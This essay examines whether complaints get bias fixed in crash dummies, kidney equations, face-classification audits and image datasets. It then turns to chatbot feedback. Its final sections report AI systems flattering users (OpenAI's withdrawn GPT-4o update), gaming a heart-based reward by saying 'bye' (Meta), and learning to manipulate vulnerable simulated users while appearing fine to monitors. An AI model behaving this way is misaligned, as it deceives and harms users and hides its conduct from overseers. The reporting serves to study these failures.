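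Engineers made the female crash dummy mostly by scaling down the male one. It is 4 feet 11 inches tall and weighs 108 pounds, smaller than about 95% of American women. The reason for its size is that airbags in the 1990s killed children and small adults in low-speed crashes, often because they sat close to the dashboard or steering wheel. Congress ordered NHTSA in 1998 to make airbags safer for people of different sizes, and the resulting rule required tests with the small female dummy from 2003. In the frontal test for star ratings, it sits in the passenger seat and the male dummy is in the driver's seat.

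Campaigners for a better female dummy usually cite two figures. After adjusting for age, height, weight and the severity of the crash, researchers at the University of Virginia found in 2019 that a woman wearing a seat belt had 73% higher odds of serious injury in a frontal crash than a man. NHTSA estimated in 2013 that a woman was 17% more likely to die than a man of the same age in a similar impact.

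Both figures describe mainly older cars. In NHTSA's 2022 repeat of its analysis, the gap in deaths was about 18% in cars from model years up to 2009 and about 6% in those from 2010 onwards. For model years 2015 to 2020 it was 2.9%. Newer cars have been in fewer fatal crashes, so the last estimate is uncertain, but the gap has shrunk sharply without a new female dummy. Better belts and airbags probably protected everyone and helped women most, and the small dummy introduced in 2003 may have contributed.

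The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, raised another doubt in 2021 when it found that part of the raw difference in injuries arises because men more often drive heavier vehicles and women are more often in the car that gets hit. When the institute compared similar crashes, most of the gap in serious injuries disappeared, but women were still about twice as likely to suffer a moderate injury such as a broken bone, and leg injuries were a particular problem. The argument for a new dummy is therefore now stronger for injuries than for deaths, and campaigners who quote the 17% figure without its date overstate the case.

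Pressure for a new dummy nevertheless grew. Maria Weston Kuhn, who needed emergency surgery after a crash in 2019, later came across the injury figures and founded a campaign group, Drive US Forward. Senators from both parties introduced a bill to make NHTSA adopt the most advanced dummies, including female ones. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told NHTSA to plan how to fill the gaps in what its dummies could measure. Humanetics, which developed the new female dummy and would make money from its adoption, also argued for it.

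In November 2025 the US Department of Transportation published the design of the THOR-05F, a crash dummy whose neck, collarbone, pelvis and legs follow female anatomy. It carries more than 150 sensors, but it still represents a very small woman. Researchers in Sweden have built a dummy of average female size to test for whiplash in rear-end crashes, but no American rule requires its use.

Publishing a design lets companies build the dummy and experiment with it but doesn't require anyone to use it. To require it, NHTSA has to add the specifications to federal regulations and then amend the crash tests, and each step involves a proposal, public comments and a final rule. When the department released the design, it said it would consider the dummy for star ratings once it had a final rule. Some carmakers objected that the THOR-05F may exaggerate the risk of injury. If it does, engineers who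 design a car around its readings could make the car less safe for real women. The objection therefore deserves testing, even though it comes from companies that would pay for any redesign.

### A multiplier for race

Doctors rarely measure directly how well kidneys filter blood, because doing so takes hours. Instead, they estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up when the kidneys fail. The result is called the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR. A healthy young adult scores around 100, and a patient who scores below about 15 is likely to need dialysis or a transplant.

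From 1999 the standard American equations also included race. In the studies behind them, Black participants had a higher measured filtration rate on average than others with the same creatinine level, so the researchers added a multiplier. Many doctors attributed the difference to greater muscle mass, though the evidence for this was thin. The 2009 version multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.159.

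For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.7 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation gave an eGFR of 18.0 if his doctor recorded him as not Black. If the doctor recorded him as Black, the multiplier raised it to 20.8. In the United States, a patient can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once eGFR falls to 20 or below, so with the same blood test, the man could start only if he was recorded as not Black.

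Unlike an oximeter's algorithm, this adjustment was public. Laboratory reports often printed two results, one of them labelled "African American", and medical schools taught students to pick the right one. Some students asked why. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston dropped the multiplier in 2017 after students and doctors objected, and a few other hospitals followed. The University of Washington, where the medical student Naomi Nkinsi was among the campaigners, dropped it in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

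With hospitals using different formulas, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology, the kidney specialists' professional body, set up a joint task force that summer. It considered 26 approaches and heard from patients and students as well as specialists. Some kidney doctors warned that simply deleting the multiplier would make Black patients' kidneys look worse than they were, which could lead doctors to withhold some drugs, lower the doses of others or turn away willing kidney donors.

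In September 2021 the task force recommended a new equation, which researchers had refitted without race. It gives the man in the example a filtration rate of 19.1 whatever his race, so he can join the queue. In the data the developers used to check the new equation, the old one overestimated filtration rates by a median of 3.7 units for Black participants and 0.5 for others. The new one underestimated them by 3.6 for Black participants and overestimated them by 3.9 for others. The error for Black patients is about as large as before, but it now makes their kidneys look sicker instead of healthier, so they get referred sooner. In exchange, the task force accepted some loss of accuracy for everyone else. It also urged doctors to make more use of cystatin C, a second blood marker, because an equation that combines both markers is more accurate for all groups.

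The national transplant network then banned race-based formulas for its waiting list in July 2022. From January 2023 it required hospitals to recalculate earlier eGFR results for Black patients on the list and credit them with any waiting time they had lost. The Associated Press reported that by mid-March 2024 more than 14,300 people had gained time, two years on average, and more than 2,800 of them had received a transplant. Jazmin Evans, a Philadelphia patient who had joined the list in 2019, learned from her hospital that she should have qualified in 2015. She received a kidney within months. Hospitals could make these corrections only because they still had old creatinine results on file.

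### Who complained and who could agree

| | Oximeters | Crash dummies | Kidney equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main complainants | Researchers and doctors | Researchers, campaigners and members of Congress | Medical students and doctors |
| Who decides | ISO and the FDA | NHTSA | Kidney organisations, then the transplant network |
| First steps | Warnings in 1987 and 1990 | Small female dummy in compulsory tests from 2003 | A Boston hospital drops the multiplier in 2017 |
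| Main change | ISO edition in 2026 | New design published in 2025 | New equation in 2021 |
| Interval | 39 years from the first warning | 22 years | 4 years |

The intervals depend on the starting date. The kidney equation also took 22 years if counted from 1999, when the race multiplier appeared. But once a complaint had caught on, the kidney doctors moved much faster than the other bodies. The oximeter study and the joint task force both date from 2020, in the same country and amid the same arguments about race and medicine. The task force finished in a little over a year, while the FDA still had only a draft nearly six years after the study appeared.

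Cost explains a good part of that. A laboratory can change an equation by updating its software, and no company's profits depended on the old one. Oximeter makers have to redesign sensors, run trials and seek clearance, and they had lobby groups ready to dispute the number of volunteers. The kidney campaigners could also start with a single hospital. A student could persuade it to drop the multiplier on its own, whereas a hospital that distrusts its oximeters can't recalibrate them. Each hospital that dropped the multiplier made a national decision more urgent.

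Hospitals have large budgets and can buy different oximeters, but there is no sign in the record that they put much pressure on manufacturers before 2020. The chocolate makers who complained to Kodak could see the fault in their own advertisements, whereas a faulty oximeter still shows hospital staff a plausible number. The harm falls on a patient who didn't choose the device and doesn't know that it is wrong.

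## Do published audits get AI systems and datasets fixed?

An audit, in which outsiders test a product and publish the results, can expose defects that the people harmed by them never notice. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known audit of an AI product. Joy Buolamwini, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Timnit Gebru, then a researcher at Microsoft, tested software that classifies a person in a photograph as male or female. The software came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. The companies sold it to developers, who built it into their own apps, so a woman whom an app labelled as a man would rarely have known whose software was at fault.

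### A test set of politicians

The face datasets that researchers then used for testing contained few dark-skinned women. The US government released one of them, IJB-A, in 2015 and intended it to be geographically diverse. Of its 500 people, only 22 (4.4%) were darker-skinned women, and nearly 60% were lighter-skinned men. If a program misclassifies 34.7% of darker-skinned women, those errors add only 1.5 percentage points (0.044 × 34.7) to its average error rate on IJB-A.

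Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own reference standard, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. It contained official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose because their parliaments had many women and their populations differ in skin colour. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces, so the same errors would add 7.4 points to the average. A dermatologist sorted the faces on the six-type Fitzpatrick skin scale, and the researchers counted the top three types as darker. They labelled skin type rather than race partly because cameras' default settings favour lighter skin. For this they cited Lorna Roth, whose interviews are the source of the Kodak story.

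IBM's program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, Face++ 34.5% and Microsoft's 20.8%. None misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The portraits should have been easy to classify, since the subjects faced the camera in even light.

### Private notice, then names

Buolamwini and Gebru ran their tests in May 2017. On 19 December they sent the three companies a version of the paper that did not name the companies. The *New York Times* named the companies 52 days later, on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented the study at a conference on 24 February, together with IBM's updated results.

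This procedure comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. The version for biased software is called coordinated bias disclosure, and people who report flaws in language models have also borrowed from security practice. In security, the delay stops attackers from using the flaw before the maker fixes it. Attackers aren't a concern with a biased classifier, so the delay mainly gives the company time to reply and start on a fix.

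In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on 21 August 2018 and added Amazon and a small Miami firm called Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between a program's error rates for the groups with the highest and lowest rates.

| | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 20.8 | 1.52 |
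| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 34.4 | 16.71 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.50% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.37% | Not tested | 31.37 |

IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. Error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall.

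### Did the audit cause the repairs?

Nobody had tested Amazon's or Kairos's software on the benchmark in 2017, so we can't tell whether either company's had improved. Amazon's error rate might have been 31% all along, or it might have fallen from 45%. FedScoop, a news site about government technology, described the two companies as a kind of control group, but without earlier results the comparison isn't strong evidence that naming companies works.

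Raji and Buolamwini added Kairos to the second test because it had publicly discussed *Gender Shades*, and Amazon because police were using its product. Both companies already knew about the problem. Kairos knew from the first study, and Amazon knew by June 2018 at the latest, when Buolamwini sent it a letter. Although Kairos's founder said the issue mattered to him personally, as a member of a minority, its program still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women six months after the publicity.

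IBM's case is less clear because its new version came out only two weeks after the *Times* article, and IBM was already promising it when the article appeared. Two weeks is too short to collect new training data and rebuild a product, so the public naming can't have started that work. The private notice may have prompted it, or IBM may already have been working on it. Microsoft and Megvii released their new versions more than four months after the article, so the publicity could have influenced them. Microsoft also employed one of the two auditors, so it may have heard the complaint in ways the others did not.

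Darker-skinned women gained the most, as one would expect from a targeted repair. But they also started with the highest error rates, so an ordinary upgrade that cut every group's errors by the same proportion would have produced the same pattern.

The second audit left photographs out of its error rate if the program could not find a face in them. Suppose a program fails to find a face in 20 of 100 pictures of darker-skinned women and misclassifies 8 of the other 80. Its error rate is 10%, although it has failed on 28 of the 100. A company could therefore lower its measured error rate by making its program give no answer for difficult faces. Nothing suggests that any of these companies did so, but the omission is awkward because Buolamwini's own struggles with face detection inspired the project, as *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* says. That account comes from the Algorithmic Justice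 League, the campaign group she founded.

The companies' statements when they released the new versions are better evidence. Microsoft and IBM both referred to *Gender Shades*, and Microsoft said it had expanded its training data to cover more skin tones, genders and ages, which addresses the exact complaint. The companies had not been given the benchmark's photographs, so they could not have trained their programs on them. The audit very probably led Microsoft to fix its system sooner, and perhaps Megvii too, though nobody can say by how much.

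IBM's repair was only half finished by the auditors' measure. In its own version of the audit, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. IBM counted only the answers its program gave with at least 99% confidence, whereas the auditors counted every answer. Both figures can be correct, but a customer who uses every answer will see an error rate closer to the auditors' figure.

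*Gender Shades* is famous partly because it led to fixes, so it is a poor guide to what a typical audit achieves. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed et al., 2024) reviewed audits by academics, journalists, regulators and others, and found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed almost all of the second audit. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, called it "misleading". His main point was that guessing someone's gender (facial analysis) is a different task from matching a face to a name (facial recognition), and uses different technology and training data. He argued that a bad result on the first is therefore weak evidence about the second, which is the one police use. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF,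 made the same complaint about the newspaper coverage.

They were right about the distinction, but tests found bias in face recognition too. In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, published tests of 189 face-recognition algorithms. Depending on the algorithm, the software wrongly matched photographs of different people 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Amazon's software was not tested. Wood had written that Rekognition ran on Amazon's servers and could not be downloaded for outside testing.

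Wood also objected that the auditors had used an outdated version, since Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018. They ran their test in August, on the version Amazon was then selling. He said Amazon had tested the newer version on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Outsiders could not check that test, and it sorted people by ethnicity, which is a loose guide to skin colour.

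His complaint about confidence levels was more reasonable, because the audit did not report any and Amazon advised police to rely only on matches with at least 99% confidence. However, Rekognition's default threshold was 80%, and an Oregon sheriff's office that Amazon had promoted as a satisfied customer told the news site Gizmodo that it set no threshold.

In the post, Wood repeatedly treats the lack of customer complaints as evidence that the product works. Wood wrote that the audit's results did not match "what we've heard from customers", and that no customer had reported confusing the two features. But Amazon's customers were developers and police departments. The people in the photographs were affected by the product but did not use it, and they had no account with Amazon through which to report anything.

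In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, IBM left the face-recognition business. Microsoft and Amazon stopped selling the technology to American police, Amazon initially for one year. Campaigners had been citing *Gender Shades* in letters to companies and officials since 2018, so the audit contributed to these decisions, but the protests seem to have determined their timing.

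Microsoft later announced that it would retire gender classification, which addressed an objection that better accuracy could not. As Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged, labelling everyone male or female does not account for transgender people, and the companies never explained whether their programs classified sex or gender identity.

### ImageNet was already changing

IBM had also responded to *Gender Shades* by building a dataset called Diversity in Faces from photographs on the photo-sharing site Flickr. The owners of the photographs had licensed them for reuse, but nobody had asked the people in them whether they wanted to help train face recognition. After earlier complaints about being left out of datasets, people now complained about being included without permission. According to *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020), IBM's dataset was one of several that their makers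 deleted after outside investigations.

ImageNet, the collection of 14 million labelled pictures that helped start the current era of AI, drew complaints about its labels. Its makers took their categories from WordNet, an English dictionary database, and paid online workers to check which pictures fitted. The 2,832 categories for people included racial and sexual slurs. In September 2019 the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford attracted wide attention with ImageNet Roulette, a website that applied these labels to photographs people uploaded of themselves. White users got silly job titles, while some Black users got racist terms.

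ImageNet's makers then announced that they would remove 600,040 pictures. *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images* (Ruiz, 2019) linked the removal to the art project in its headline and noted that the announcement came five days after the pair opened an exhibition on the subject in Milan.

The dataset's makers, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), write in *Towards Fairer Datasets* that they began the clean-up in September 2018, blocked downloads of the full collection in January 2019 and submitted their findings for review in August, before the website went viral. They had marked 1,593 of the categories for people as offensive or potentially so. The art project may well have hurried the announcement, but it can't have started the clean-up. Their post does cite *Gender Shades*, which appeared seven months before they began, as evidence that face software was failing some groups.

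In March 2021 ImageNet (2021) announced that it had removed 2,702 of the full dataset's categories for people, leaving 130. Many of the extra deletions were harmless labels that a photograph cannot show, such as "philanthropist". The change did not affect the smaller set of 1,000 categories that most researchers use to compare their programs, because only three of those describe people. In that smaller set, Prabhu and Birhane found pictures taken up women's skirts and pictures of strangers on beaches. They could identify many of the people shown, including teachers and medical professionals, by reverse image search.

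### Fourteen years and a few days

The same two auditors examined 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that researchers now at MIT and New York University had created in 2006, also with labels from WordNet. Nearly 2,000 pictures were labelled with the N-word, and others had labels such as "child molester". VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that more than 1,700 papers had cited the collection. Anyone could have searched the labels for slurs in the fourteen years before the audit, but the auditors knew of no earlier critique.

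MIT withdrew the collection within days of Prabhu and Birhane publishing a draft of their paper in June 2020. Press attention seems to have mattered as much as the paper. The Next Web (2020) reports that MIT acted after the news site The Register contacted it, and Prabhu and Birhane say the withdrawal followed press coverage.

Prabhu and Birhane had suggested reviewing the labels, as ImageNet had done, but the creators went further and withdrew the whole dataset. They said the pictures, at 32 by 32 pixels, were too small and too numerous for people to check by eye, apologised, and asked other researchers to delete their copies. Two smaller collections of pictures drawn from the dataset, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, stayed online and are still among the most common tests in machine learning. Their labels are ordinary words such as "truck" and "frog", so they avoid the worst of the problem.

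### Abuse images in LAION-5B

By then image datasets were too large for people to inspect. LAION, a German non-profit organisation, published an index of about 400 million captioned pictures in 2021 and later one of more than five billion, LAION-5B, which Stability AI used to train its image generator Stable Diffusion. Birhane, Prabhu and a colleague warned in *Multimodal datasets* (2021) of "serious issues" with the first index, including pornography and racist stereotypes. 404 Media reported in *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* that messages in LAION's public chat show its leaders knew in 2021 that the links might include images of child sexual abuse. LAION still released the larger index, and says it had applied its own filters for illegal content.

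In December 2023 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 3,226 suspected child abuse images in LAION-5B, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers mostly used software that compares each image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. They did not look at the pictures, and they reported the matches to child-protection centres in the United States and Canada.

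LAION took both indexes offline when the Stanford study came out, which it had not done after the 2021 warning. A complaint about stereotypes put nobody at risk of prosecution, but the Stanford team identified specific files that are illegal to possess, which created a legal problem for everyone who had downloaded the full dataset.

Repairing the dataset took much longer than withdrawing it. The Decoder's *Researchers find child abuse images in training data for AI image generators* reported that LAION first hoped to return the dataset in the second half of January 2024. LAION (2024) released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August, after working with Stanford and with child-protection organisations that supplied lists of links and fingerprints. It had removed 2,236 links, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024).

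Cleaning the index does not change models already trained on the old one. Stanford had recommended that, where feasible, companies stop distributing models trained on LAION-5B. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, around the time the cleaned index came out. Other users then uploaded a copy there.

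### Withdrawn data that stayed in use

When the withdrawal of a dataset fails, the usual reason is that copies still circulate. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) traced what happened to two datasets that their makers took down in April 2019. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's dataset of about 10 million pictures of supposed celebrities, many of whom were fairly ordinary people. DukeMTMC was video of people walking around Duke University. The researchers Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace had shown that companies linked to mass surveillance were using both datasets, and that the people in them had not consented.

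Peng and his co-authors read a 20% sample of the papers that cited either collection, or a dataset or model derived from one. In papers published in 2020, after the withdrawal, they found 73 uses of DukeMTMC and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M, which suggests totals of roughly 365 and 270. Most researchers were using derivatives, such as cropped or cleaned versions, which nobody had withdrawn. The original MS-Celeb-1M was still available through file-sharing sites.

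Confusion probably contributed as well. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", which gave users no reason to stop using it. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's ethics rules, but not on the dataset's page. The licences banning commercial use disappeared along with the websites. Of 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, only three repeated the restriction to non-commercial research.

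Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have declined since. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects using the dataset in December 2022. But its search relied on Google and the dataset's name, so it could easily have missed some projects, and it would not have found private or commercial use.

These failures have led some critics to doubt that withdrawal is the right remedy. *Multimodal datasets* calls it "often a step backwards", because it leaves the underlying problems unaddressed. Crawford and Paglen worry that when a dataset is taken down, outsiders can no longer study the assumptions built into systems that learned from it. Peng and his co-authors would keep withdrawal, but they want creators to state clearly that people should stop using the data, and conferences to check whether the papers they accept rely on a withdrawn dataset. That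 seems more practical where people never agreed to have their pictures included, since keeping the data available for study continues the harm they are complaining about.

### Faces with permission

The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, the test that got the companies to improve, ran into the same objection. The Algorithmic Justice League no longer provides it to outsiders because European privacy law now protects many of the portraits.

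Sony, which makes cameras and many of the world's camera sensors, published a replacement of sorts in the journal *Nature* in November 2025. Its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE, has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Sony paid the participants, obtained their informed consent and lets them withdraw their pictures later. Participants reported their own pronouns and ancestry, so testers don't have to guess them from faces. When Sony's researchers tested existing programs on FHIBE, some were less accurate for people who use "she" and "her", partly because those people's hairstyles varied more. An auditor who split the results only by gender and skin colour would have missed that explanation.

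FHIBE is far smaller than Diversity in Faces, which had about a million images, because asking permission limits how many images can be collected. It is large enough for testing, but no company has to run the test or publish its score.

NIST's continuing tests of face recognition have wider reach, because companies submit their products voluntarily and buyers read the results. The best algorithms now make very few mistakes overall, but false matches are still often most common among older women born in West Africa and rarest among men born in eastern Europe. The software reports a match when a similarity score exceeds a threshold, and a customer normally sets one threshold for everybody. A threshold that produces almost no false matches for one group can therefore produce many for another.

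Raising the threshold reduces false matches but also loses some true ones. The *Guardian* reported in December 2025 that British police leaders had learned from a government-commissioned test in September 2024 that the software for searching the national police database was biased. They raised the threshold enough to reduce the bias considerably, but the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the leaders reversed the change the following month.

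The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's counterpart to NIST, had found that at one setting the software returned false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%. The results became public in December 2025, more than a year after police leaders learned of the problem. The Home Office then said it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias and would begin testing it in 2026.

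## What do ordinary users' complaints change in a chatbot?

Chatbot users see every answer and can object to it straight away, with a button or in public, whereas people misidentified by face-recognition software seldom find out which program made the mistake. In 2025 OpenAI twice reversed a change to ChatGPT within days of users complaining. Both reversals concerned GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. Users' ratings had helped cause the problem that led to the first reversal.

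### The update OpenAI withdrew

A sycophantic model flatters users or agrees with them when it should be accurate. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also trained the model on fresher data and changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and gave no figure for how much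 the user ratings contributed.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of people on the old one. The users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI's rulebook, the Model Spec, discourages sycophancy, but the company's release process did not test for it. OpenAI had to choose between the good results and a few testers' unease, and it released the update.

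The A/B test was unlikely to catch this defect because it measured whether users approved of the model's answers, which is what training had rewarded. The expert testers judged the model by the Model Spec and their own experience, so they could notice a problem that did not show up in the ratings.

OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring usage and feedback. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

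The complaints very probably hastened the rollback. OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it was watching, and it fixed the exact behaviour people were complaining about. It thanked "everyone who's spoken up" in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But some of its own testers already had doubts, and the repair was easy because the previous version was ready to use. If that version had been just as sycophantic, OpenAI would have had to train a new one, and the complainants would probably have waited much longer.

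### How much approval is too much?

Suppose a developer scores two possible answers to the same question with two reward signals. The numbers are invented.

| | Main signal | User approval |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering answer | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Candid answer | 0.7 | 0.5 |

If user approval gets a share w of the weight and the main signal gets the rest, the total scores are

flattering: 0.4(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.4 + 0.5w

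candid: 0.7(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.7 − 0.2w

The flattering answer wins when 0.4 + 0.5w is greater than 0.7 − 0.2w, which happens once w exceeds 3/7, or about 43%.

Below that threshold, the candid answer still wins, so a developer may see no harm in adding a little more weight to user approval. Suppose three teams each propose moving 15% of the weight from the main signal to user approval. With any one change, the candid answer wins by 0.67 to 0.475. With all three, approval has 45% of the weight and the flattering answer wins by 0.625 to 0.61. Testing the changes one at a time would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI's changes were more varied, and real training adjusts the chances of many answers, but a combination of changes that each look harmless can favor flattery in much the same way.

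Users' ratings helped cause the chatbot's flattery, and their complaints helped end it. These weren't necessarily the same users, but one person could do both without contradicting themselves, because a thumbs-up rates a single answer, while people who complained about flattery were often objecting to a pattern. Someone who enjoys the first compliment may find it unsettling by the tenth. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

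OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good. Volunteers might get to try some updates early, though people who volunteer to test a chatbot probably like it more than most users do. OpenAI also said it would announce even subtle updates, and its release notes now record some small changes, such as one in January 2026 that made a model's default personality more conversational.

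### What Meta learned from hearts

Meta has published an experiment that varied how much weight its chatbot's training gave to user approval. People using Meta AI can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart. They used its predictions as a reward signal alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, which had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They then tested three versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

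| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The "bye" column shows the model gaming its reward. Users often gave a heart as they were leaving, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned to say goodbye more often, and the version with the highest weight sometimes did so on every turn while the user was still talking. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

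The 28% rise was small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to about 128, and the model that achieved it scored 16% lower on helpfulness. Han and colleagues preferred the version with a weight of 0.1, which lost much less helpfulness.

The hearts also came disproportionately from certain kinds of conversation, including companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Someone who asks the chatbot to fix a spreadsheet formula is less likely to send it a heart and so has less influence on the training. The predictions sometimes penalised the model for rightly refusing a request, because people rarely send a heart after a refusal.

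Han and his co-authors had a good reason to try this, since the raters companies hire may not want what ordinary users want. But *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on Meta's social chatbots in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, concluded that predicted user reactions were unsuitable as a direct target for this kind of training. Users often rated the final answer but not the clarifying question before it, so a model trained on these ratings would learn to give a long answer when it should have asked what the user meant. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, which the report compares to the problem at OpenAI. Meta's developers kept the predicted thumbs-ups as one of several scores for choosing which sample replies to train on, where they could do less harm.

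### Approval of harmful answers

Flattering answers are mostly an annoyance, but people may also approve of answers that harm them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A developer who read a random sample of the conversations would find little wrong, and the ratings would also be good. Because the users were simulated, the study shows that training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it happens in real products.

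Evidence from real users suggests something similar. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, or in which a user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Severe cases were rare, with the most common kind occurring in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations rated with Claude's feedback buttons, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a thumbs-up more often than average.

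Perhaps those users did want to be told what to do, and people who bother to rate are not a random sample. But a rating given at the time can't include later regret, and some people who had sent messages that Claude wrote for them later said they regretted it, one saying "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues also found conversations in which Claude called other people "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. The user may like such an answer and give it a thumbs-up. The partner or parent it describes is an affected non-user who hasn't seen the conversation and can't rate it.

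### Who presses the buttons?

OpenAI does not appear to have published any breakdown by age, sex, language, country or subscription type of the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. *Constraining Participation* noted in 2024 that the number and characteristics of people who had submitted feedback were not freely available. The remaining evidence comes from small studies and data about users in general.

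In the May 2023 survey in *Constraining Participation*, 63% of respondents were men and more than three quarters were aged 18 to 34. Daily users were more likely than others to give thumbs ratings, and people who had used AI tools before were more likely to write comments. Respondents came through the researchers' own social media accounts, forums for AI enthusiasts and a paid survey site that was limited to fluent English speakers. The results may therefore describe early adopters more than people who give feedback.

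The wider user base has changed since then. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, 37% of users whose names could be classified had typically feminine names in January 2024, and 52% did by July 2025. Use was also growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. But Gizmodo reports that people aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the messages in the same study, which excluded under-18s. That is far more than their share of the adult population, although counting messages gives extra weight to heavy users. If frequent users are still the most likely to rate answers, the ratings may be even less representative than the messages.

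What people say in their feedback is also skewed. Of the 152 survey respondents who had written comments, most wanted to improve the product or report a fault. Social or ethical concerns were the least common main reason. Only about 17 of the 152 had heard back from OpenAI.

Companies can also find defects without waiting for users to flag them. *CharacterFlywheel* describes how developers noticed in live conversations that their chatbot often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi. This was partly because the reference standard, a model that scored answers during training, was biased towards English replies. The developers collected new comparisons to correct this bias, and on a difficult test the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

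Google has tried something similar with its internal assistant for programmers, who rarely pressed the feedback buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* used a language model to detect satisfaction or frustration in what the programmers typed next, such as a demand to fix something that still didn't work. It found a signal in about 8% of exchanges, over 13 times as many as the buttons had produced, and negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. Two researchers checked a sample and agreed with the model 75% of the time. Programmers whose messages were more negative were slightly less likely to come back, so some could leave before they ever press a button.

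### GPT-4o goes and comes back

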